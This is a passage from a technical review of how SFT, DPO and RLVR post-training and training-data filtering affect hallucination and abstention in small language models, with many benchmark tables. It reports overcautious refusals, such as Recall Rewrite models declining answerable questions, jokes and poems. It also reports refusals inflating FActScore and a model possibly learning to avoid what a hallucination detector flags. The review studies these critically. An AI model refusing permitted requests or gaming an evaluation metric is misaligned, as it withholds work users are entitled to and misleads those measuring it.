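| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,210 | 45.7% | 66.3 | 43.8 |
| RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,520 | 51.8% | 72.4 | 49.1 |

To take the refusals out, suppose a model refuses r of n prompts and scores f on average on the rest. The published score F is then

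$$F = \frac{100r + (n-r)f}{n} \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{nF - 100r}{n-r}$$

For the DPO checkpoint, the adjusted score is (500 × 66.3 − 100 × 200) / 300, or 43.8. From SFT to RLVR, the published score rose by almost 38 points and the adjusted score by less than 16, so more than half of the apparent gain came from scoring each refusal as a perfect biography.

The adjusted score still favors the later checkpoints if they skip the people they know least about. If DPO made the model no more accurate on the 300 people it still wrote about, the SFT model would also have scored 43.8 on those 300. Its overall average of 33.5 would then require a score of about 17 on the other 191 people it described. Such a score is quite plausible for obscure people, since ChatGPT, a much stronger model, scored 16% on the rarest names in the original FActScore test. So the whole improvement from SFT to DPO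 could come from skipping harder people.

The number of claims per biography supports the same conclusion. The SFT model averaged about 9 supported and 21 unsupported claims in each biography it wrote. After DPO, the averages were 17 and 21. The biographies were longer but contained just as many unsupported claims, so almost all of the drop in total unsupported claims came from the model writing fewer biographies.

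RLVR probably improved the biographies themselves. If the final model declined the same 200 people as the DPO model and 29 more, the extra refusals could have raised the adjusted score to at most 48.5, and only if the DPO model had scored zero on all 29. The actual score was 49.1. The two models may have declined different people, but refusals could explain the whole gain only if they followed an unlikely pattern.

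People who read the model's answers see less hallucination, whatever caused the reduction. The RLVR model made 57% fewer unsupported claims than the SFT model and slightly more supported ones. But it refused nearly half of the requests, including some about people it could have partly described.

On WildHalu, where many of the names are of better-known things, the later stages changed much less:

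| Checkpoint | Refusals, of 500 | Supported share | Unsupported claims | FActScore without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7 | 77.9% | about 1,970 | 75.3 |
| DPO | 25 | 76.6% | about 2,310 | 75.3 |
| RLVR | 29 | 78.5% | about 1,980 | 77.1 |

The DPO model refused only 5% of these prompts, compared with 40% of the biographies, and its accuracy didn't improve. It made about 17% more unsupported claims than the SFT model because it wrote more. If DPO had taught the model to state facts more accurately, some improvement should have appeared here too.

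Some of the change after SFT may also come from the new data rather than the DPO loss, since changing the training data can alter the supported share even without DPO. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on about 3,500 human-written conversations, and the resulting model had a supported share of 37.3% on biographies, compared with 30.7% for the official SFT checkpoint. Refusals explain almost none of that difference, since their model refused for only three people. An SFT model trained on answers limited to facts the base model knew reached 47.3%, slightly above the official DPO checkpoint.

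### Knowledge and abstention in Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 models also have public checkpoints, in more than one size. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) built the models and tested them after each training stage. One test was PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.

| Test and stage | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, after SFT | 29.3% | 48.6% | 55.7% |
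| PopQA, after DPO | 29.3% | 46.3% | 55.4% |
| PopQA, after RLVR | 29.1% | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| TruthfulQA, after SFT | 46.8% | 55.7% | – |
| TruthfulQA, after DPO | 56.1% | 67.9% | – |
| TruthfulQA, after RLVR | 55.0% | 67.6% | – |

DPO left the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA unchanged and slightly lowered the larger models' accuracy. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy by 17 to 19 points. This fits the view that small models lack facts that a preference stage can't supply. The prompts for the two smaller sizes contained 15 worked examples, which strongly encourage a model to answer, so knowing when to abstain has little chance of helping a model on this test.

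After DPO, TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 points at 8 billion parameters and 12 at 70 billion. The model had become better at recognizing common misconceptions, but it could answer no more questions about obscure people than before, so TruthfulQA alone makes DPO look more successful against hallucination than it was.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the same checkpoints on questions without a definite answer. The benchmark combines 20 datasets. Some questions have a false premise, some have no known answer, and others omit necessary information, such as a request for a dog's dose of medicine that doesn't give the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. An abstention can be a plain "I don't know" or an explanation of what is missing.

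Recall rose through SFT and DPO for most kinds of question. The main exception was questions with missing context, for which recall dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions. Training on thousands of solved math problems does little to teach a model that some problems can't be solved.

RLVR then lowered recall. Lambert and colleagues had used it to reward correct math answers and following precise instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Neither reward trains the model to say that a question has no answer. In OLMo 3, the model refused slightly more biography requests during its RLVR stage, rising from 200 to 229. RLVR is a way of computing the reward, and its effect on abstention can depend on what the reward checks.

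Abstaining on an impossible question is also easier in one respect than abstaining on an unfamiliar one. No reader has the information to answer a question about a dog of unknown weight, but a model's ability to give a poet's birthplace depends on what it has stored. The rise in recall is therefore only indirect evidence about invented facts. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, also agreed with human labels only 88% of the time.

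### Preference data that ignore truth

The results above come from developers who selected their data carefully for many skills. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tried a simpler recipe on four small base models: Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama 7B. They used about 100,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained one version of the resulting SFT model with PPO and another with DPO.

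Unlike the public checkpoints, this design uses the same collection of conversations in both stages, so new subject matter can't explain a change between them. The reward model for PPO had 6 billion parameters and ranked 69% of unseen pairs correctly.

Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell for every model, by 25% on average across PPO and DPO. Most of the decline happened during SFT, although the paper's title suggests that RLHF is to blame. The preference stage, which was based on general helpfulness, didn't reverse the decline.

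The size of the decline may be misleading. The models chose among four or five options, so random guessing would get 20–25% right. Models this old and small may have started not far above that level, and a fall toward it could reflect difficulty with the format as much as newly learned falsehoods.

In another test, Li and colleagues showed the models stereotyped statements about groups of people and asked whether they agreed. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly during SFT. The researchers suggest that the data made the models more inclined to go along with users. A model with that inclination would also be more likely to accept a false premise.

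Preference pairs that directly contrast true and false answers can have a very different effect. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), DPO on 21,000 such pairs cut the measured hallucination rate of Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct from 85.5% to 37.7%. However, the automatic detector that measured the rate was trained on the same dataset as the pairs, an overlap the paper acknowledges. The model may therefore have learned to avoid whatever the detector flags, including features of style unrelated to truth. A fact-check against outside sources would be needed to tell how much of the reduction was real.

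### More confidence in wrong answers

A preference stage can also make errors harder to catch without changing how many there are. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the four Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, including the base model, on 22,267 questions from PopQA and another trivia set. They measured the model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For example, a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

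The table shows the answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The last column follows from the other two.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right, of all questions | Confident and wrong, of all questions | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% |

If the model is well calibrated, no more than 5% of these answers should be wrong. The base model stays within that limit, but all of the later checkpoints exceed it. SFT multiplied the number of confident errors by 4, DPO by a further 2.4 and RLVR by a further 1.4. Confident correct answers also increased, so part of the change is a general increase in confidence.

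The model's choice of first token also became more certain at every stage. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes a related change in Qwen3 4B. During reinforcement learning, scores on held-out questions rose early and then leveled off, although the model received no reward for these questions. The paper attributes the early rise to the model concentrating its probability on fewer answers.

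Huang and colleagues call post-training "a primary driver" of confident errors, and one of their experiments suggests that the DPO loss helps cause them. The standard loss keeps rewarding a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers, even when the gap is already wide. When they limited this gap more strictly where the model was uncertain, Mistral 7B made up to 35% fewer confident errors than with standard DPO.

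However, confident errors can also increase without a preference stage. On PopQA, they rose more than elevenfold from the base to the finished version of both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, neither of which had a preference stage of its own.

The study is less reliable on the total number of errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, one table gives the base model an accuracy of 55.3% across both question sets, while another gives 32.1% on one set and 48.6% on the other. These figures conflict because an average can't be higher than both of its parts. The tables also disagree on the effect of Meta's training, with accuracy falling in the first and rising in the second. The results for confidence are consistent in direction, but they can't show whether the finished models hallucinate more often.

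A model can therefore learn from preference training to say "I don't know" more often, while its probabilities become a less reliable guide to whether the answers it still gives are correct.

### Does the effect depend on size?

Ouyang and colleagues provide the widest range of sizes. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, their automatic graders judged the following shares of TruthfulQA answers to be both true and informative:

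| Training | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base model | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| RLHF | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

The last row is the InstructGPT recipe. Its lead over SFT is 2 points for the smallest model, 21 for the middle one and 42 for the largest. In a separate human evaluation, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 base model of the same size.

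The smallest model did benefit from RLHF when the pretraining text was left out, scoring almost twice as high as the SFT model on TruthfulQA. Ouyang and colleagues had added the text to protect other abilities, such as reading comprehension, and at this size it seems to have canceled most of that gain. Every size used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, so a weaker reward model can't explain the smaller gain.

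Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2022. According to HackerNoon's *Helpful and harmless AI alignment training improves performance*, which reproduces part of that research, RLHF lowered small models' average score on seven language tasks when the prompt contained no worked examples, and raised large models' average score. Only some of these tasks depend on recalled facts, so the average measures general ability more than hallucination.

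Newer results give less reason to think that small models are a special case. Tülu 3 gained almost as much on TruthfulQA at 8 billion parameters as at 70 billion, and Kirichenko and colleagues found the same broad pattern across training stages at both sizes. They also found almost no effect of size on abstention when they compared finished Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which suggests that small size alone doesn't explain why a model guesses instead of abstaining.

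That conclusion may not hold for models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, because the stage-by-stage tests at that size used base models from 2020 to 2023, which were trained on much less text than current ones. OpenBMB's recent small models often abstain, but their results don't show which training stage caused this.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. OLMo 3 was asked for biographies of many obscure people, which it could decline to write, and DPO greatly reduced its unsupported claims. Tülu 3 was tested on PopQA with worked examples that encouraged it to answer, and DPO made no difference. When a task supplies a text, the model hallucinates by adding material of its own, and a reward for fuller answers may encourage that.

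The preference data matter at least as much. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, TruthfulQA accuracy rose by 9 points during DPO in Tülu 3, while Li and colleagues found a decline that DPO did not reverse. Tülu's preference data included the SFT model's own answers and nearly 11,000 prompts that the model should not simply comply with, such as questions outside its scope. Li and colleagues used Anthropic's preference pairs, which came from conversations about helpfulness and harm. The base models also differed, so the data alone can't explain the difference in results. In FLAME, training on preference pairs chosen for instruction following made biographies less accurate.

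The choice of scoring rule can even reverse the result. Ouyang and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. RLHF without pretraining text raised the 6-billion-parameter model's truthfulness from 76% to 93%, but lowered the share of answers that were both true and informative from 21% to 19%. The model had become more truthful by giving true but uninformative answers about three quarters of the time.

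The form of a model's answers can also distort its confidence scores. Huang and colleagues tested a second series of checkpoints based on Mistral 7B. The SFT model wrote whole sentences where the base model wrote a name, and uncertainty about ordinary words lowered its average confidence. The drop in errors made with at least 95% confidence, from 0.84% of answers for the base model to 0.06% after SFT, is therefore not good evidence that SFT made the model less overconfident. At a cutoff of 80%, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model, 6.6% against 6.0%.

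Comparisons of finished models are also hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to versions trained by SFT on long reasoning from the large model DeepSeek-R1. The versions trained on this reasoning, which had no preference stage, hallucinated much more. But large models that had gone through extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning also hallucinated more than their ordinary counterparts. The lack of a preference stage can't explain both results, and both groups had been trained for long reasoning.

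### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies varies the size, the SFT data and the preference stage independently. A decisive experiment could start with four base models from one family, with about 1, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and the same pretraining text. Each would go through two separate SFT runs, one on ordinary example answers and one on the same answers without the facts that the smallest model can't recall. The two datasets would need the same prompts, the same number of refusals and about the same number of claims per answer, because each of these can affect how often a model guesses.

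One copy of each SFT model would then go through DPO on ordinary preference pairs. A second copy would receive more SFT on the preferred answers from those pairs, for the same number of training steps. The second copy is needed because an improvement after DPO could simply come from the additional good answers. The two copies would differ only in the loss and in whether they see the rejected answers. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) uses part of this design by comparing reasoning models, where possible, with the checkpoints from which their training started.

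Four sizes, two datasets and two continuations give 16 finished models. Training each with three random seeds would bring the total to 48 and show how much the results vary by chance.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers would ask each base model every test question many times to find out which ones it could already answer. Afterward they would count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for the questions the base model could and could not answer. For biographies, they would also compare the models on only the people every model wrote about, so that skipping the hard ones would not improve a model's score. People would check a sample of the automatic judge's verdicts for every stage, since a change in style may cause the judge to make errors.

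The competing views predict different changes in the number of wrong answers when DPO replaces the additional SFT:

| View | With ordinary SFT answers | With SFT answers limited to known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation teaches guessing | Large drop | Large drop |
| Unknown facts in the SFT data cause guessing | Possibly a drop | Little change, because few guesses remain |
| Small models know less | Little change except through abstention | Little change except through abstention |
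| Ordinary preference training rewards confident errors | Rise | Rise |

Let W be the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. The most informative quantity is how much more DPO helps after ordinary SFT than after SFT on known facts:

$$I = (W_{ord}^{SFT} - W_{ord}^{DPO}) - (W_{known}^{SFT} - W_{known}^{DPO})$$

Suppose DPO lowers W from 60 to 40 after ordinary SFT, but only from 35 to 33 after SFT on known facts. Then I is 18, and DPO was mostly repairing damage done by the SFT data. If DPO instead lowers W from 35 to 15 after SFT on known facts, I is zero. DPO then removes guesses that remain even with better SFT data, which is the result to expect on the view that imitation teaches guessing.

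The test would need more questions than most current studies use. With 500 questions and error rates near one half, the standard error of I is about 4.5 points if the four results are independent, so a value of 8 points could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 questions, the standard error drops to about 1.4 points. Using the same questions for every model should reduce it further.

A much smaller version of this experiment is already possible for one model size. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B both on ordinary answers and on answers limited to known facts, and they leave open whether later training would add to the gains. Ettinger and colleagues released the preference data for that model. Running the same DPO stage on both SFT models, with two additional SFT runs for comparison, would take four training runs. Becker and colleagues' two SFT datasets also differ in refusals and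 length, so anyone running the experiment would first have to match the datasets on both.

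## Can supervised fine-tuning alone teach a small model its limits?

With the right example answers, SFT alone can make a small model abstain about as often as a fully trained one. It can also remove some errors from the answers the model still gives. The lack of a preference stage therefore can't be the root cause of guessing, although adding one may also reduce it. However, a model made cautious by SFT alone states fewer facts and refuses some questions it could have answered.

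### Labels for sure and unsure

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters answer every training question before fine-tuning. They then added "I am sure" to the correct answer in the training data if the model had got the question right, and "I am unsure" if it hadn't.

They scored the results by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They ranked the answers by confidence, calculated for each right answer the share of answers up to and including it that were right, and averaged those shares. If two of four answers are right and rank first and second, the score is 100%. If they rank first and fourth, it is (1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%.

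Each cell below gives the score with the labels, then the score after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Short factual questions, trained subjects | Same, new subjects | Multiple-choice exam, trained subjects | Same, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 93.2 / 92.9 | 69.4 / 68.4 | 25.0 / 24.2 | 24.8 / 26.1 |
| 7B | 93.6 / 93.3 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.7 / 66.4 |
| 13B | 94.4 / 94.0 | 77.3 / 64.1 | 68.9 / 51.9 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

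The average gain was about 10 points for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and close to zero for the other two. The large gain is partly due to a weak baseline, because ordinary fine-tuning left the 13-billion model with lower scores than the 7-billion one in two of the four tests. The smallest model scored about 25% on the exam, the same as random guessing among four options, so it had little knowledge to be sure or unsure about.

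### How Recall Rewrite works

One label for a whole answer is too coarse for chat data, where an answer may contain 20 claims and the model may know 16 of them. Recall Rewrite, the method that Becker and colleagues used to limit answers to known facts, checks each claim separately:

1. GPT-5 mini splits a human-written answer into claims and marks the ones that require stored knowledge. Opinions and logical inferences stay in.
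2. For each marked claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions that make sense without the original prompt. The base model answers each one twice.
3. GPT-5 mini decides whether each of the ten answers agrees with the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
4. The claim stays if at least two questions received an agreeing answer and no more than two received a contradicting one.
5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

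The base model then goes through ordinary SFT on the rewritten answers.

One answer in the dataset contained the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of Qwen3 4B's ten replies agreed with it, and three named another city. All five questions had at least one agreeing reply, so the claim easily passed the first threshold. But three questions also had a contradicting reply, one more than the rule allows, so Recall Rewrite removed the claim.

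Removing the claim was probably a mistake. All five questions asked for both the city and the year, and nine of the ten replies gave the right year. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, was kept even though only four replies agreed with it, because none contradicted it. About 5% of the removed claims had at least six agreeing replies, and 19% had no contradicting replies.

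The two thresholds help with different faults in the questions. Requiring agreement on two questions helps when one of them gives the answer away, and tolerating some contradictions helps when a question is vague enough to have several valid answers.

In total, 302 of 3,467 answers became refusals. One of these answers had correctly identified quoted lyrics as coming from "Dear Prudence". The base model could name the Beatles as the song's performers, but it attributed the lyrics to U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times. Other refusals made no sense, such as when GPT-5 mini replaced the answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza with a refusal, although it had removed no claims from that answer.

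Using GPT-5 mini cost $44, or about 1.3 cents per answer. At that rate, filtering Alpaca's 52,000 examples would cost around $660, slightly more than generating them did.

### Results for Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with standard SFT on the unfiltered answers and with two methods that start from the base model's own answers. The SFT half of FLAME trains on those answers unchanged, while Evidence Rewrite first removes any claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The table shows the results for 500 biographies. The unsupported claims and the last column were calculated from the published figures.

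| Training of Qwen3 4B | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported share | FActScore, refusals count as 100% | FActScore without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 | 33.6 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,830 | 34.0% | 33.4 | 32.6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 | 52.4 |
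| Alibaba's finished chat model | 243 | 6,100 | about 3,980 | 60.5% | 79.3 | 59.7 |

Recall Rewrite and Alibaba's finished model, Qwen 3 Instruct, refused about equally often, and the difference between their published FActScores is not statistically significant. So about 3,500 example answers were enough to make the base model as cautious as the finished one. But the finished model was much more informative, giving about 24 supported claims in each biography it wrote, compared with 10 for Recall Rewrite.

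This comparison isn't controlled, because Alibaba used different and far more extensive training, and its model may have seen some of the test material. But more ordinary SFT data didn't help. When Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on the much larger Tülu 3 SFT dataset, the model refused one biography and had a supported share of 34.4%.

Training on the model's own answers had helped Llama 2 70B, but FLAME failed with a base model of 4 billion parameters. The smaller model makes more mistakes, and FLAME leaves them in the training data. Evidence Rewrite did better after removing them, which suggests that they contributed to FLAME's failure. However, it also produced over a quarter fewer supported claims than standard SFT.

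On OLMo 3 7B, SFT with better data matched the later training stages on some prompts but not on others. On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite had a supported share of 82.7%, compared with 78.5% for the best official checkpoint, and refused 40 of the 500 prompts. Refusals can't explain the lead, because its FActScore without refusals was also higher, at 81.0 against 77.1 for the final RLVR checkpoint. On biographies, the same score was 42.9, slightly below the official DPO checkpoint's 43.8 and well below the 49.1 after RLVR.

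### How much of the gain is silence?

The experiment that varied only the share of known facts did not show whether the remaining biographies had improved. Here Becker and colleagues also compared Recall Rewrite with standard SFT person by person, which allows a better estimate.

Both models wrote biographies of 248 of the 500 people. In those biographies, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, and Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. About 48.5% of standard SFT's claims about these people were therefore supported, compared with 36.0% of its claims overall. Skipping the other people accounts for about 12 points of the rise from 36% with standard SFT to 56% with Recall Rewrite, and changes in the biographies account for about 8.

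Refusals account for even more of the improvement when it is measured by the number of errors. Recall Rewrite made about 7,000 fewer false claims than standard SFT, and about 5,100 of the avoided claims concerned people it declined to describe. Those refusals also removed about 1,400 true claims, so they avoided between three and four errors for every true claim lost. In the biographies that both models wrote, Recall Rewrite avoided fewer than two errors for every true claim it left out.

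Most of Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals were sensible. Standard SFT answered for 248 of the same people, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. The only one of these people it got mostly right was Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil.

The biographies that Recall Rewrite did write were also shorter, which by itself lowers the number of errors. Cutting standard SFT's claims at random to the same length would have left about 8.9 true and 9.4 false claims per biography. Recall Rewrite's biographies had 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims, so it was somewhat selective about what it left out, but on average it stated no more facts than standard SFT.

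On WildHalu, refusals explain less of the improvement. The supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and about 5 of those 7.6 points remain among the 444 names that both models described. For example, standard SFT described the software package Monocle3 as a brain implant, while Recall Rewrite correctly described it as a tool for analyzing genetic data from single cells. But Recall Rewrite gave more false claims than standard SFT for 78 names, including the Pokémon Glaceon, which it described as having wings.

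A test of the thresholds gives cleaner evidence that the choice of facts matters. Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals in the training data at 100 and required both answers to agree on at least three questions. The resulting model refused 65 biographies, compared with 66 under the default rule, but 49.8% of its claims were supported, up from 43.9%, and it made slightly more supported claims in total. The stricter rule made no real difference on WildHalu, and a small difference between two training runs can arise by chance.

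### Refusing questions that have answers

On UnknownBench, Recall Rewrite refused more of the unanswerable questions but also about twice as many of the answerable ones. The refusal rates below for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Source of the unanswerable questions | Unanswerable refused, standard SFT | Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
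|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with nouns replaced by invented ones | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

On the false-premise set, refusals rose more for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, so the model became slightly worse at telling the two apart. It improved by a few points on the other two sets. Some refusals of answerable questions may be appropriate, since a 4-billion-parameter model may not know the answer.

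Refusals of creative requests can't be excused that way. In a test of 541 prompts with formatting instructions, Recall Rewrite refused 30, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The training data contained refusals of such requests, including "Tell me a funny joke!", and the model had learned to imitate them. Becker and colleagues suggest never turning an answer into a refusal if no claim was removed, which is simple and would probably help.

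### Filters that add few refusals

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, estimate what a model knows without quizzing it. They look at the probabilities the base model gives to the words of the example answer. For each token x, they compute

$$CCP(x) = \frac{P(\text{alternatives with the same meaning})}{P(\text{alternatives with the same meaning or a contradictory one})}$$

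Suppose the model, completing a sentence about Poland's capital in 1640, gives Warsaw a probability of 0.5, Kraków 0.3 and the word "a" 0.2. The word "a" neither matches nor contradicts Warsaw, so it is left out, and Warsaw's value becomes 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The uncertainty of a whole claim is 1 minus the product of its tokens' values. UNITcut removes the most uncertain quarter of the claims and has another model rewrite the answer.

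Wu and colleagues tested UNITcut with several mixtures of human-written answers on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and the share of true claims rose every time. With the full set of expert-domain answers, Llama's share of true claims in biographies rose from 50% to 71%. GPT-4o rated Llama's answers less informative in all 16 comparisons, but Qwen's more informative in 11 of 16.

When Becker and colleagues used UNITcut on Qwen3 4B, the model refused only three biographies and gave 5,043 supported claims, nearly the same number as after standard SFT. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100. This is the best evidence that SFT alone can make a small model more accurate without reducing the number of supported claims it gives. The gain is much smaller than Recall Rewrite's because UNITcut hardly teaches the model to abstain.

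A second version, UNITref, keeps the original answers but adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. These warnings would help readers little, because their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left alone) was between 49% and 55%, where chance is 50%. Even the best possible cutoff on the uncertainty scores would have reached only 57–66%. The models learned to report their uncertainty fairly well, but that uncertainty poorly predicted which claims were false.

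*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) filters whole training examples instead of individual claims. Its method, NOVA, has the base model answer each training prompt several times. An example ranks high if those answers agree with one another and with the answer in the example, and a separate model rates the example's quality highly. Llama 3 8B is then trained on the top 5%.

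NOVA raised FActScore on biographies from 42.4 to 50.3 with the original Alpaca data, and from 41.9 to 50.5 with a version that had answers by GPT-4. The models answered every prompt and gave about as many facts per biography as before, so neither refusals nor shorter answers explain the gain. Training on less data explains little of it, because the 5% chosen by quality alone scored 43.7 on the GPT-4 version. NOVA also did better than two models trained with SFT on all the data and then with DPO for factual accuracy.

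Choosing examples only by how familiar they were to the model raised the score further, to 55.6. But the model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of instruction following, fell to 48.6, compared with 64.6 for the full method. The most familiar examples apparently don't teach a model enough about how to answer.

### Penalizing risky words

Another approach is to keep the training examples and change the loss. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) label how well supported each sentence of an example answer is. For factual tokens in risky sentences, they add a penalty proportional to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the example's token. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9, so it mainly discourages certainty. It applies only where the example's token would remain the most likely one after the correction.

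The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, is too small to rely on. With one weaker and one stronger penalty, its score fell slightly below that of plain SFT.

All three tests supply documents, so they don't measure whether the model makes up fewer facts when answering from memory. This also limits what we can conclude from NOVA's poor result in the same comparison, where it scored 67.2 on Llama 3.1 8B, below plain SFT. Xu and colleagues also used different training data and a different model to rate quality.

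### Practice with things that don't exist

Filtering must be repeated for every base model because each one knows different facts. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) avoids this with HypoTermInstruct, a dataset of questions about invented terms, which no model can know. Each question also mentions a real term, and the example answer explains the real term and states that the invented one is unknown.

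The researchers trained 400 pairs of models with LoRA, using 100 training settings on base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Both models in a pair had the same settings and number of examples, but for one of them, HypoTermInstruct examples replaced about 13% of the ordinary ones. The design is unusually careful, since most studies of hallucination rely on one or a few training runs.

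| Model | Median change on invented terms | Median change in FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, finished | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +25.0 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, finished | +25.9 | +0.6 |

Gemma became much better at recognizing invented terms it hadn't seen in training, but its biographies improved by less than a point. Llama hardly learned to recognize invented terms. These results suggest that the learned behavior is narrower than the general awareness of the limits of knowledge that Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel describe. A small model can learn to notice that "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" doesn't exist and still invent a career for a real person.

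The side effects were mostly small. Scores on a broad knowledge exam fell by about 0.3 points, and direct refusals to explain real terms rose by up to 1.8 points. Safety scores for the base models fell by about 2 points, perhaps because the new examples contained no refusals of harmful requests.

### Using SFT only to introduce abstention

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment of the kind Goldberg proposed, using Granite 3.3 2B. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". They then used reinforcement learning on medical exam questions and varied the reward for abstaining.

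| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Remainder, mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 39% | 3% | 58% |
| −0.25 | 39% | 21% | 40% |
| 0 | 13% | 73% | 14% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to −0.25 removed nearly a third of the errors without lowering the share of right answers. Raising it to zero made the model abstain on most questions, including many it could have answered. In this setup, starting from random abstentions also worked better than starting from R-Tuning's method of labeling the questions the model got wrong. R-Tuning had already made the model abstain about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

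## Does training on factual rewards reduce hallucination in small models?

A later training stage reduces hallucination more reliably when it rewards accuracy than when it rewards general appeal. In long answers, rewarding accuracy can remove false claims and keep most of the true ones. On short factual questions, most of the reduction comes from the model declining to answer, and a badly designed reward can produce a model that always guesses or one that hardly ever answers.

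### Ranking biographies by accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, replacing human preferences with accuracy scores. They had Llama 1 7B write ten biographies of each of 296 people and scored each biography. They then compared every possible pair of biographies of the same person and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave them 45 pairs per person, or about 13,000 in total, for DPO.

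One of the two scores tested was FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The other needed no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 7B answered the question 20 times, and the share of the most common answer became the claim's score. If 15 of 20 answers give Paris as Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, a claim about his birthplace scores 0.75. According to the published description, the claim would score 0.75 even if the biography said he was born in Lyon, because the score measures how sure the model is about the question. It therefore favors topics on which the model is confident, whether or not the claim is right.

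The researchers tested the models on 59 other well-known people. They repeated the experiment with questions about common medical conditions. The table gives the average number of claims per answer.

| Llama 2 7B | Biographies: correct | False | Medical: correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Meta's chat version, with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
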